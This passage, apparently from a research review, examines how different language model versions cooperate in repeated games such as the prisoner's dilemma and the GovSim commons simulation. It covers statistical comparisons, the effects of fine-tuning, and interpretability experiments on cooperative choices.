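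GPT-4o mini kept cooperating against its own interest and its stated goal, which looks like a cooperative disposition but could also be a habit of opening with cooperation. A match with a 75% chance of ending after each round lasts 1.33 rounds on average, so about three-quarters of all moves are opening moves. The model therefore had little chance to retaliate, which alone could explain why it cooperated more here than in longer matches, where it cooperated about 87% of the time.

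Gemini responded more to the expected length of the match. It cooperated in 85% of moves when the chance of ending was 10% and in 77% when the chance was 25%. In the 25% tournament with these newer models, no type gained or lost a copy, which Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret as a balance between cooperative and exploitative strategies. The rounding is a simpler explanation, because a type with two copies keeps exactly two unless it scores about 12% above average or 13% below. The researchers also ran each condition only once, so a few unlucky matches could have changed which types survived.

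### Is evolved cooperation spontaneous?

| | Models | Stated goal | Rounds | Talk | Written reasoning | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o | Maximize own units | 12, not told | No | Brief, step by step | 5 per model |
| Willis and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Follow an assigned attitude | 1,000 | No | A strategy written in advance | 100 per condition |
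| Zúñiga Bolívar, both studies | Eight models from 2025 and 2026 | Follow an assigned attitude | 1,000 | No | A strategy written in advance | 500 per condition |
| Willis and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini | Follow an assigned attitude | 20, known | No | A strategy written in advance | 100 per condition |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | gpt-3.5-turbo, gpt-4o-mini, gemini-1.5-flash-preview-0514, gemini-2.5-flash, claude-3-haiku-20240307 | Maximize total score | Random end, chance given | No | Reasons before each move | 1 per condition |

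The rise in giving in Claude's donor societies is spontaneous in the broad sense that nobody told the agents to be generous and their stated goal was selfish. The prompt asked agents to think carefully about how much to donate in the first round, which implied that they would give something, but giving declined among GPT-4o agents with the same prompt.

The answer is less clear for a single agent in a later generation. An agent in the tenth generation writes its strategy after reading advice from the most successful agents of the ninth, and that advice may recommend opening with a gift of more than half its units. If a researcher had written the same advice in the prompt, the agent's cooperation would count as elicited, and the only difference here is that other agents wrote it. The society may have discovered cooperation, as the strict definition of Wu and colleagues requires, while many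 of its members learned it from their prompts.

In the studies with assigned attitudes, the prompts elicit cooperation from the "cooperative" and "collective" strategies from the start. Selection then shows which instruction earns the most points under a given scoring rule, not what a model would do without an instruction. Without any agent wanting it to, a cooperative attitude can take over because it earns more points, just as short answers took over in the arithmetic market because they cost less.

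The scoring rule also determines which kind of success counts. Vallinder and Hughes ranked agents only against others in the same society, and every society consisted of copies of one model. If whole societies had competed on total wealth, the successful Claude societies would easily have beaten the GPT-4o ones. In a mixed society, a GPT-4o agent that gave 6% might have survived on donations from Claude agents, unless they noticed its record and stopped giving to it.

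## How results change from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo and later models

A statement such as "GPT-4 cooperates" can be too broad, because snapshots that share a product name can behave very differently. Piatti and colleagues, for example, gave three OpenAI snapshots the same instructions in GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a lake, a pasture or a river. The two newer snapshots preserved the resource far more often than the oldest.

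| | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | gpt-4-0613 | gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | gpt-4o-2024-05-13 |
| Runs that lasted 12 months | 1 of 15 (6.7%) | 6 of 15 (40.0%) | 8 of 15 (53.3%) |
| Average survival in months (95% interval) | 3.9 (2.4 to 5.4) | 6.6 (4.0 to 9.2) | 9.3 (7.1 to 11.5) |
| Catches above the sustainable limit | 27.1% | 15.7% | 10.8% |

GPT-4's interval overlaps with GPT-4 Turbo's but not with GPT-4o's. Two models can differ even if their intervals overlap, so testing the difference directly is better.

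Fisher's exact test calculates how likely a difference between small samples would be if it were due to chance alone. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had 30 runs between them, and seven lasted the full year. If the models were equally good, chance alone would decide which seven lasted. There are 2,035,800 ways to pick seven runs out of 30. GPT-4 has exactly one of the seven in 75,075 of them and none in 6,435, which together make 4.0% of the total. A result equally lopsided in GPT-4's favor is just as likely, so the two-sided p-value is 0.08. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05 before they call a difference statistically significant.

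The same calculation gives p = 0.014 for GPT-4 against GPT-4o and p = 0.72 for GPT-4 Turbo against GPT-4o. By this test, GPT-4o did better than GPT-4, and GPT-4 Turbo probably did too. The test gives almost no reason to rank GPT-4o above GPT-4 Turbo.

If GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had kept their survival rates over 30 runs each instead of 15, the evidence for a difference between them would have been stronger, with a p-value of about 0.005. At April 2024 prices, a full run cost about $30 with GPT-4 and $11 with GPT-4 Turbo, so the extra 15 runs of each would have cost roughly $600.

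### The lake accounts for most of the difference

Each model's 15 runs consist of five runs in each of three scenarios, and almost all of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo comes from one scenario. The table gives the number of runs that lasted the year and the average survival time.

| | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | 1 of 5, 5.2 months | 5 of 5, 12 months | 5 of 5, 12 months |
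| Pasture | 0 of 5, 1.8 months | 0 of 5, 2.0 months | 1 of 5, 6.6 months |
| River | 0 of 5, 4.6 months | 1 of 5, 5.8 months | 2 of 5, 9.2 months |

GPT-4 Turbo managed the lake perfectly but ruined the pasture after two months in every run, although the arithmetic is the same in both. The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo was therefore not a general ability to share a resource that doubles each month.

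A test that compares the models within each scenario gives a different p-value. At the lake, six of the ten runs by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo survived, and only one of the six was GPT-4's. If chance decided which six survived, the probability of that split would be 5 in 210, or 2.4%. The pasture provides no information because every run failed. At the river, the only surviving run was GPT-4 Turbo's, which had a probability of one half. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 1.2%, and doubling that to include an equally extreme result in GPT-4's favor gives p = 0.024. The same method gives p = 0.005 for GPT-4 against GPT-4o.

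These values make the difference look more certain, but they are valid only if the runs are independent. Piatti and colleagues set the temperature to zero and expected little randomness to remain. Five runs of one model in one scenario may therefore be closer to five copies of a single run than to five independent runs. If so, the evidence is weaker than both tests indicate, and testing new scenarios would be more informative than repeating the old ones.

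The ranking also depends on the measure. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o both had a perfect survival rate, but GPT-4 Turbo's fishermen caught an average of 108.8 tons each over the year, out of a possible 120, while GPT-4o's caught 71.4.

Even within this paper, model names are sometimes inconsistent. The results for the universalization sentence (the added line about what happens if everyone takes too much) have a row for GPT-4 but none for GPT-4 Turbo. In that row, the sentence raised each fisherman's total by 11.2 tons to 120, so the total without it must have been 108.8. GPT-4 Turbo's total was 108.8, while GPT-4's was 32.5. The figures for the pasture and the river also match GPT-4 Turbo's, so the row probably reports GPT-4 Turbo's results. The greedy-newcomer experiment has a similar problem, since the text names GPT-4o but the lake baseline is GPT-4 Turbo's.

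### Why "GPT-4 cooperates" is incomplete

Wu and colleagues used gpt-4-0314, released in March 2023, three months before the gpt-4-0613 snapshot used in GovSim. Neither study included the other's task, so the effect of changing snapshots is unknown. Running the March snapshot in GovSim's lake scenario and the June snapshot in the pricing game would help measure it.

The settings differed as well. Wu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 in the guessing and pricing games. When they varied it in the pricing game without communication, the firms kept their prices above the competitive level at 0 and 0.7, but at 1.2 the prices no longer stayed reliably in the range the researchers count as cooperation. The same model snapshot can therefore pass or fail the same test depending on the temperature, which many summaries leave out.

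The history a model is given is another such setting. Because gpt-4-0314 had a context window of only about 8,000 tokens, Wu and colleagues gave each firm the last 20 rounds in full and a summary of older ones, up to 400 rounds. A newer model with a larger window could be given the full record. But in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, some models cooperated less when they were given more of the history, so upgrading the model and lengthening the history at the same time would mix two effects.

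A complete claim includes the model version and temperature as well as the result. One example is that gpt-4-0314, at a temperature of 0.7, learned to keep prices high in a long pricing game. Another is that gpt-4-0613, at a temperature of zero, let the lake collapse in four out of five runs. Both claims can be true, but neither supports a general statement about GPT-4. Some studies don't give enough detail for a claim this specific. For example, the framing experiment by Lorè and Heydari lists its model only as "gpt-4".

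### A test in which GPT-4 Turbo showed skill

A newer model can be better at games without being more cooperative. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares models by their regret, the difference between what a player earned and the most it could have earned by choosing the same action in every round. If the best such action would have earned 100 points and the player earned 90, the regret is 10. When a player learns well, its total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

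GPT-4 Turbo did at least as well as GPT-4 in repeated games where the models were not given the payoff table. After each round, the researchers told each model how much each of its options would have earned against the other players, and the model gave the probability with which it would play each option next. The researchers ran six kinds of two-player game 20 times each, as well as 100 randomly generated games with three or four players.

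One of the six games is a prisoner's dilemma, which shows why regret doesn't measure cooperation. Two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 2 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 1. Defecting therefore earns 1 point more in every round, whatever the other player does, so a player can lower its regret only by defecting more. Over 25 rounds, two players who always cooperate earn 75 points each and have a regret of 25 each, while two who always defect earn 50 points each and have a regret of 0.

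GPT-4 Turbo's good scores here are evidence that it learned from payoffs at least as well as GPT-4 did. They aren't evidence for or against its better record at the lake, where a selfish agent that plans ahead also has a reason to hold back.

GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo also showed limits in two harder tests, where Park and colleagues could not rule out for either model that regret kept growing in proportion to the number of rounds. In one test, the researchers waited for the model to state its probabilities and then made the option it favored the worse one. In the other, the better option alternated from round to round, with some noise added.

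### Whether the old snapshots can still be run

Repeating the 2024 comparison may already be impossible. Microsoft's *model retirements* listed June 6, 2025 as the retirement date for gpt-4-0314 and gpt-4-0613 on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and as the earliest possible retirement date for the GPT-4 Turbo snapshot that Piatti and colleagues used.

*OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026* (2026), a third-party guide checked against OpenAI's documentation on July 31, lists gpt-4 and gpt-4-turbo among the models due to shut down on OpenAI's own service after September 24, 2026. Once a model is shut down, the standard service no longer accepts requests for it. Researchers who want to fill the gap between Wu and colleagues' results and GovSim's will first need to check whether each snapshot is still available.

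Models with downloadable weights don't have this problem, because anyone can keep a copy. GovSim lists the exact files for its open models, several of them compressed to use less memory. A rerun should use the same files, since compression can change a model's answers. For closed models, the surviving evidence may soon be whatever prompts, settings and answers the original researchers saved.

### Twenty-five models and ten kinds of cooperation game

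The widest comparison across versions is Felipe Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, which found little effect of extended thinking. It covers 826,990 decisions by 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Cooperation rates range from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Affonso calls this a 48-fold difference. The ratio is so large mainly because the lower cooperation rate is close to zero, and it would be half as large if GPT-5 Nano had cooperated 3% of the time. The 70-point gap is a more stable measure.

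The rates are averages over ten games, although the paper's opening figure labels them as rates for the prisoner's dilemma. Four are versions of that dilemma and three are public goods games. The other three involve a shared resource, a restaurant bill that diners split equally, and the El Farol game, in which going to a bar is worthwhile only if fewer than 60% of the players go. Neither going nor staying home is clearly the cooperative choice in El Farol, so part of the average does not measure cooperation in the usual sense.

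Still, the models differed much more in cooperation than in some other skills. Their scores in coordination games all fell between 0.62 and 0.85. Claude and GPT-5 Nano both coordinated fairly well, so a poor understanding of games in general is unlikely to explain the 70-point gap in cooperation between them.

### Is there a trend from one generation to the next?

According to Affonso, cooperation fell across generations of OpenAI's models and rose across Google's. OpenAI's rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini, through GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 Nano and GPT-5 Mini, to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. These models differ in size as well as generation, since Nano models are smaller than Mini models, so it is fairer to compare only models with the same size label.

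| Product line | Cooperation rate, older to newer |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5 Mini | 50.3%, 38.5%, 6.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-5 Nano | 15.1%, 1.5% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4 | 53.7%, 23.0%, 48.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash, 3 Flash | 8.3%, 28.5%, 56.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro | 56.2%, 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0%, 70.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 | 70.4%, 71.5% |

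With this check, cooperation still fell in OpenAI's small models and rose in Google's Flash models. Each of these models played several hundred games, so chance cannot explain changes this large. The larger models changed differently. Cooperation fell and then mostly recovered in OpenAI's larger models, and it barely changed in Anthropic's. Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated about 20 points less than Gemini 3 Pro.

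The paper also overstates what a customer would notice. It warns that an organization upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that "defects 33 times more frequently", but the factor of 33 comes from comparing the cooperation rates of GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano. GPT-5 Mini cooperated about an eighth as often as GPT-4o Mini and defected nearly twice as often (93.7% of the time, compared with 49.7%). That is still a large change for a business that depends on the agent's cooperation.

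The models changed in reasoning as well as size between generations. OpenAI built GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano to reason before they answer, while GPT-4o Mini does not. Affonso's catalog nevertheless lists all three as models without thinking. Some of the fall in cooperation may therefore come from the switch to reasoning, which sharply reduced cooperation in several of Li and Shirado's pairs. Running GPT-5 Mini at its lowest and highest reasoning effort would show how much.

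Better reading of the game history could partly explain the change across Google's models. Affonso labelled the two options with neutral letters and shuffled them to cancel out any preference for a letter or a position. By his description, the letter for cooperation could change from one round to the next, which would make the history of a game hard to follow. A model that lost track of it would struggle to sustain cooperation. Testing Gemini 2.0 Flash with fixed letters would show whether it was unwilling to cooperate or confused.

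### How the models treat cooperators and defectors

A single cooperation rate also doesn't show how a model's cooperation depends on what its partner does. Affonso calculated how often each model cooperated just after its partner cooperated and just after its partner defected.

| Model | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 62.9% | 5.6% |
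| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.0% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

The decline from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini involved two changes. GPT-4.1 Mini returned cooperation almost as often as GPT-4o Mini but forgave much less. GPT-5 Mini largely stopped returning cooperation as well.

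Google's Flash models became better at returning cooperation, but Gemini 3 Flash almost never cooperated after a defection. Where partners sometimes defect by mistake, it could do worse than its average suggests, because one accident could end cooperation for good. GPT-4 reacted similarly to a single defection in experiments by Akata and colleagues.

Most of the Claude models cooperated after their partner cooperated and rarely after their partner defected, which is close to tit-for-tat. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated slightly more with partners who had just defected than with those who had just cooperated. Affonso could not tell whether the model's training or something else caused this.

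### Cooperation in the last round

The prompts gave the number of rounds, so a model could know which round was the last, when its partner could no longer respond. Affonso cites research finding that people cooperate in about 10% to 20% of final rounds. The models split into very different groups.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
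| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

The two Gemini Pro models played a combined 117 final rounds and cooperated in none of them. In earlier rounds, they often cooperated with partners who could reward them for it. Gemini 3 Flash followed the same pattern, and it also defected in *CoopEval*'s one-shot games, where the only round is also the final one. The two results are consistent, even though one study reports a model that cooperates more than half the time and the other reports a model that always defects.

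Claude Opus 4.6 behaved almost the same in the last round as in the one before. Its 57% cooperation rate is an average that includes partners that always defect, so its rate with cooperative partners was probably higher. Affonso suggests that these Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, and notes that their explanations mention fairness even in the last round.

This is some of the better evidence for a cooperative disposition, because nobody told the models to cooperate and they could no longer gain by it. Affonso also recognizes that the models may cooperate because they don't reason backwards from the end of the game. Asking Claude in a separate test which choice earns more in round ten would help distinguish the two explanations. If Claude answered correctly and still cooperated, we could rule out ignorance.

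Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits the group less well because its cooperation rate nearly halved in the final round. It also defected in *CoopEval*'s one-shot games, where the prompt told it to maximize its own points. If that instruction was enough to make it defect, it would value cooperation for its own sake only weakly.

### Different partners for different models

Affonso tested the largest Claude models, which scored high, under a different design from the Haiku models, which complicates the comparison. Sixteen mostly smaller and cheaper models played each other, copies of themselves and scripted strategies, with five trials for each combination of game and partner. Nine larger models played only the scripted strategies, with one trial per combination. All four Claude models with rates near 70% are in the second group, and both Haiku models, with rates near 40%, are in the first.

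The two groups' partners behaved differently. After the first round, 72% of Opus 4.6's decisions followed a partner's cooperation, compared with 50% of Haiku 4.5's. This greatly affects how often models cooperate if they mostly copy their partner.

We can use the response rates in the table above to correct roughly for differences in partner behavior. At those rates, Haiku would cooperate in about 37% of rounds after the first and Opus in about 68%, given the mix of partner behavior each model saw. If Haiku had seen cooperation as often as Opus did, its rate would be about 51%, and the gap would shrink from 31 points to 17.

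The correction may go too far, because some partners respond to the model's behavior. A tit-for-tat program cooperates more with Opus partly because Opus cooperates more. The effect of the partner mix is therefore uncertain, but it is large enough to weaken Affonso's suggestion that cooperation rises with a model's capacity. Running Haiku against only the same scripts as Opus and comparing their games would resolve this uncertainty without any correction.

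The same problem affects the claim that the developer is the strongest predictor of cooperation. Among the 20 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the developer accounts for only about a third of the variation in cooperation rates. OpenAI's models range from 1.5% to 53.7% and Google's from 8.3% to 56.8%, so the developer alone is a poor guide to how a particular model will behave. Anthropic's models are the most consistent, but comparing its larger models with its rivals' smaller ones again mixes the two designs.

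### One model, very different results

Changing the experiment can affect cooperation more than changing the model version. Three studies tested a model named Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are downloadable. It cooperated 19.9% of the time in Affonso's games, gave 18.7 of its 20 tokens in the public goods game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, and cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma that Liu and colleagues ran without reasoning. These differences are larger than most of the changes Affonso reports between model generations.

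The stated goals, the partners and the chances to reward cooperation all differed, which could explain the gaps in results. Testing a single version while changing these features one at a time would help researchers judge how much of an apparent change between versions comes from the models.

The newest models Affonso tested are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it would be risky to extend his trends to models released since. In Huynh and colleagues' disaster game, GPT-5.6 Luna, a later OpenAI model, adjusted its giving to the risk when the prompt stated a selfish goal. That looks more like cooperation that depends on incentives than a further step towards constant defection. In Zúñiga Bolívar's tests, the direction of change from older to newer models also depended on the prompting style.

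### What a comparison between versions must hold fixed

To show that a new version cooperates more or less than an old one, researchers need to give both versions the same task, wording, stated goal, number of rounds, history, temperature and space for written reasoning. If the new model always reasons and the old one has no built-in reasoning, researchers can at least prompt the old one to reason and test the new one at several levels of effort. Both models should also come from the same size class, since otherwise a difference in size can be mistaken for a change over time.

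Comparisons between model versions should also control for partners. Scripted partners that ignore what the model does, such as constant cooperators and random players, treat every version the same way. Groups of copies of one model are closer to how GovSim works, but switching to a new version then changes both the player and its partners. Using both setups would separate the effect of a model's own choices from the effect of better partners.

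A fixed prompt can still favor one model, especially if the researchers developed the prompt with that model. A newer model might understand a rephrased prompt better, or recognize a famous game that the older one missed. Running several wordings of each task on both models would show whether their ranking holds.

GovSim's three scenarios are a reason to report each task separately, with enough independent runs to test the difference in each.

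## Evidence from training and from inside the models

A model that cooperates without instructions might have learned to do so from human writing, from later training to be helpful and fair, or from textbook discussions of the game it is playing. Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining that produces a base model. They then fine-tune the base model on example answers and usually reward it for answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. The three explanations overlap because pretraining text contains both friendly conversations and game theory textbooks, but they predict different results. Later training can't explain cooperation in a base model, and a model that relies on recognizing a game should change its behavior when researchers disguise the game.

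*M-CARE* (2026) argues that the "cooperative prior" of language models does not come only from human feedback, partly because two small models, Mistral 7B and EXAONE 3.5 8B, each cooperated throughout ten matches. But small models usually go through fine-tuning too. Comparing a base model with its tuned version, as *M-CARE* recommends, would be a better test.

### Base models and their tuned versions

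*CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of each of seven families of open models with up to 8 billion parameters: a base model, a version fine-tuned on examples, and a version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of the same version played 200 rounds together. The prompts set long-run points as the goal, stated a 99% chance of another round, and asked for a short explanation before each choice.

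One of the games was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each of three players can give up some of their own payoff to benefit the other two. With up to 40 past rounds visible, the base models cooperated 54% of the time on average, compared with 14% for the versions tuned on examples and 10% for the versions with further training. These averages suggest that tuning made the models much less cooperative, but the results varied greatly between model families. The table shows cooperation rates averaged over all the payoffs tested, and "tuned" refers to the version with further training.

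| Base model | Donation game: base | Donation game: tuned | Public goods: base | Public goods: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 100% | 5% | 100% | 36% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 96% | 4% | 99% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 6% | 98% | 30% |
| Mistral 7B | 48% | 15% | 48% | 89% |
| InternLM2 7B | 42% | 35% | 37% | 46% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2% | 1% | 10% | 13% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1% | 3% | 16% | 41% |

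The first three families account for nearly 90% of the fall in the donation game. In the public goods game, the tuned version contributed more than the base model in four of the seven families.

The near-perfect scores are also doubtful evidence of goodwill. The base version of SmolLM2 cooperated more than 99% of the time in five different games, whatever the payoffs. But in the traveler's dilemma, where cooperating means naming a high number, its average claim was only 4% of the way from the lowest number to the highest. Always picking the first option would produce both results if the cooperative action and the lowest number were listed first. Mistral's base version cooperated 48% of the time in both games in the table, so it could have been choosing at random.

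The tuned models responded more to the rules than the base models did. When the return on a contribution to the public good fell from 0.8 to 0.4 per unit, the base models' contributions dropped by about 3 percentage points and the tuned models' by about 10. Tuning did not simply teach the models to refuse to cooperate, since they cooperated 70% to 85% of the time in an assurance game, where each player benefits from joining a project as long as enough others join.

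Li and Shirado suggested that human feedback makes models quick to give. *CoopShift* found limited support for that idea. When the models made a single choice with no history, versions trained on preferences or rewards contributed about 9 points more to the public good than versions tuned only on examples. The difference disappeared in repeated play.

Training on mathematics had no consistent effect. Liu and colleagues tested seven training stages in the Qwen3 family. One-shot cooperation rose from 56% to 67% after training that rewarded following instructions, and was still 66% after training on mathematics. In the DeepSeekMath family, public goods contributions fell from 36% to 4% after reward training.

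*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested how well 120 pairs of base and tuned models predict people's choices in games, which is a different task from playing them. The base models predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons on games with several rounds. On one-shot games, the tuned models predicted better in 57 comparisons and worse in 14, and their predictions were usually closer to the Nash equilibrium.

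Shapira and colleagues explain this as a shift towards behavior that people endorse, such as being cooperative and fair. That explanation does not fit the one-shot prisoner's dilemma well, because the game's equilibrium is mutual defection. Tuning may teach models both to be cooperative and fair and to give textbook answers, which would conflict in a social dilemma.

### Disguising and altering familiar games

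Recognizing a game could make a model less or more cooperative, since a textbook may present defection as the rational choice or praise tit-for-tat. Paraskevas Lekeas and Giorgos Stamatopoulos found signs of both effects in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*. Their prompts told each model to maximize its own payoff, yet the three larger models nearly always cooperated until the options were renamed "Circle" and "Square".

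The smaller Llama-3-8B cooperated only 2% of the time in the named prisoner's dilemma. When the researchers presented the same payoffs as an unnamed task but kept the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", it cooperated 51% of the time on average. The model seems to have defected because it recognized the game. The original prompt also stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium, but deleting that statement alone made almost no difference.

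The researchers then generated 48 new games with random payoffs and neutral labels. Six were social dilemmas, and in those the larger models' cooperation rates ranged from 0% to 39%. The models did not play expertly in the new games either, as Qwen2.5-72B played close to an equilibrium in 42% of all 48 games and Llama-3-70B in none.

The order of the options can affect cooperation, as can their names. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested 12 open models in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Ten cooperated at least 73% of the time and the other two at most 7%, so none fell within the 20% to 50% range reported for people. Swapping the order of the two actions lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points and Llama 3.1's by 40. A model following its values or its memory of the game should not have changed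 that much.

Bin Tareaf also changed the payoffs of well-known games so that the familiar behavior was no longer advantageous. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points, and a second player accepts or rejects the offer. Normally a rejection leaves both with nothing, yet people often reject offers below about a third. In the altered version, the second player got 40 points for rejecting, so a player trying to maximize points would reject any offer below 40.

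Only one of the 12 models, the reasoning model R1-Distill, did this reliably. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which matches the human habit rather than the new rule. Qwen3-8B accepted as little as 10 points when it could have had 40. Memory explains Qwen3-32B's mistake better than Qwen3-8B's, which looks more like ignoring the payoffs altogether. The ultimatum game is not a social dilemma, but Bin Tareaf also reports that three of ten models defected in a final round when they had no endgame incentive.

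Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models in their tournaments were reasoning, because they could not have memorized matches against unfamiliar opponents. This rules out memorized matches, but a model could still recall the general advice that tit-for-tat does well and apply it to an opponent it has never met.

### Following a choice through the layers

A language model passes its prompt through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers, the model's working state, and a last step turns the final state into a probability for every possible next word. Researchers using a method called the logit lens apply that last step after each layer to see which next word would be most probable if the model stopped there.

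Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used the logit lens to compare the scores of only two words, "Cooperate" and "Defect", at each of the 32 layers (0 to 31) of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They averaged these scores over 50 prompts in which both players had defected in every earlier round.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Leaning |
|---|---|
| Layers 0 to 23 | Favors defection |
| Layer 30 | 95.2% for cooperation |
| Final layer | 39.3% for cooperation |

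The researchers conclude that a late "cooperative override" competes with the equilibrium choice and that the final layer determines which prevails. Llama-3-70B rose to 97% cooperation but ended at 82%. Qwen2.5-72B leaned strongly towards defection in its middle layers, then jumped to 97% cooperation and ended at 59%.

The late surge is the better-supported part of this account. It appeared in all three models, and in Llama-3-8B it disappeared when neutral labels replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect". The early preference for defection may mean less, because the history in these prompts repeats "Defect" many times and the early layers could be favoring that word without computing an equilibrium. In the games with neutral labels, the shape of the curve depended on which label came first. The lens also assumes that early layers store information in the same form as the last one, which may not be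 true.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos make an error in linking the final readings to actual play. They write that the readings rank the three models in the same order as their cooperation after step-by-step reasoning, with Llama-3-70B cooperating fully. But Llama-3-70B scored 0.00 in that condition, on a scale where 0 means equilibrium play and 2 means constant cooperation. The model with the most cooperative final reading therefore defected almost every time after reasoning. The lens took its reading before the model had written any reasoning, so it may have captured an initial tendency to cooperate that reasoning then reversed.

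The researchers also examined the base version of Llama-3-8B. Its leaning towards cooperation passed 60% by layer 13, peaked near 99% and stayed high to the end. Fine-tuning therefore did not create the leaning in this model and seems to have restrained it. *CoopShift* found a similar contrast in the related Llama 3.1 8B. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos suggest that the leaning comes from the cooperative tone of human writing, but the base model might also just assign a higher probability to the word "Cooperate" in that position.

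### Adjusting the model's internal state

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also intervened on the model to test whether the leaning they observed inside it affects its choice. They defined a direction in the internal state of Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the difference between its average states on two sets of prompts, then fixed the strength of that direction at layer 22. As they raised the strength from the lowest setting to the highest, the probability of cooperation rose steadily from 0% to 92.5%, and the model still wrote fluent text.

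This is good evidence that the direction can control the choice, but it is less clear that it represents cooperation. In the stag hunt, pushing the model in the "cooperative" direction made it more often choose the hare, which is safe but gives a smaller reward than hunting a stag together. When the researchers repeated their procedure on new prompts, they got an almost unrelated direction that had little effect when they set its strength in the same way.

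Chojnacki (2025), in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, chose directions with recognizable meanings. A sparse autoencoder, an extra network trained on a model's internal states, splits each state into thousands of features, many of which respond to a single concept. Chojnacki added features to Gemma-2B's internal state as it chose between "green" (cooperate) and "blue" (defect) in the fourth round of a prisoner's dilemma. The experiment covered all 64 possible histories of the first three rounds, since each round has four possible outcomes.

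Without any adjustment, Gemma-2B defected with a probability of about 55%. Adding a feature associated with "sacrifice" lowered this to 22%, and subtracting it raised the probability to 69%. A feature for good-faith negotiation lowered defection by 28 percentage points.

Features for the colors green and blue also had large effects, as expected, so a feature can change the choice without having anything to do with cooperation. Chojnacki screened 2,339 features, so some are likely to have large effects for unrelated reasons. If the "sacrifice" feature still favored cooperation after the meanings of the two colors were swapped, the case for its apparent meaning would be much stronger.

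### Training GPT-4o to be selfish or moral

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) changed the model itself. They report that ordinary GPT-4o cooperated excessively in economic games and responded little to incentives. They also cite earlier research finding that when models departed from typical human behavior, they tended to be more cooperative and altruistic.

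They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o on the choices of a purely self-interested player, along with the reasoning behind them. Another copy learned from a "moral" player who also considers what would happen if everyone acted the same way. In the standard model of such a player, by the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull, a choice is worth

(1 − k) × (own payoff) + k × (own payoff if the other player did the same),

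where k runs from 0 for a selfish player to 1 for a fully moral one. Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 3k and defecting is worth 1, so the player cooperates if k is at least one third. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5 − 4k, so k must be at least one half.

Training on a small set of examples changed behavior well beyond the original games. When prompts encouraged collusion in a pricing game between two firms, ordinary GPT-4o set prices close to the monopoly level. The selfish version charged less, and the moral version charged the least. With competitive prompts, the selfish version charged the equilibrium price and the moral version charged well below it.

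The moral version's low prices are surprising because the formula favors collusion. Each firm earns more if both charge a high price, so a firm that imagines its rival making the same choice should raise its price. Perhaps the model learned a broader idea of fairness from the moral reasoning in its training examples and extended it to buyers.

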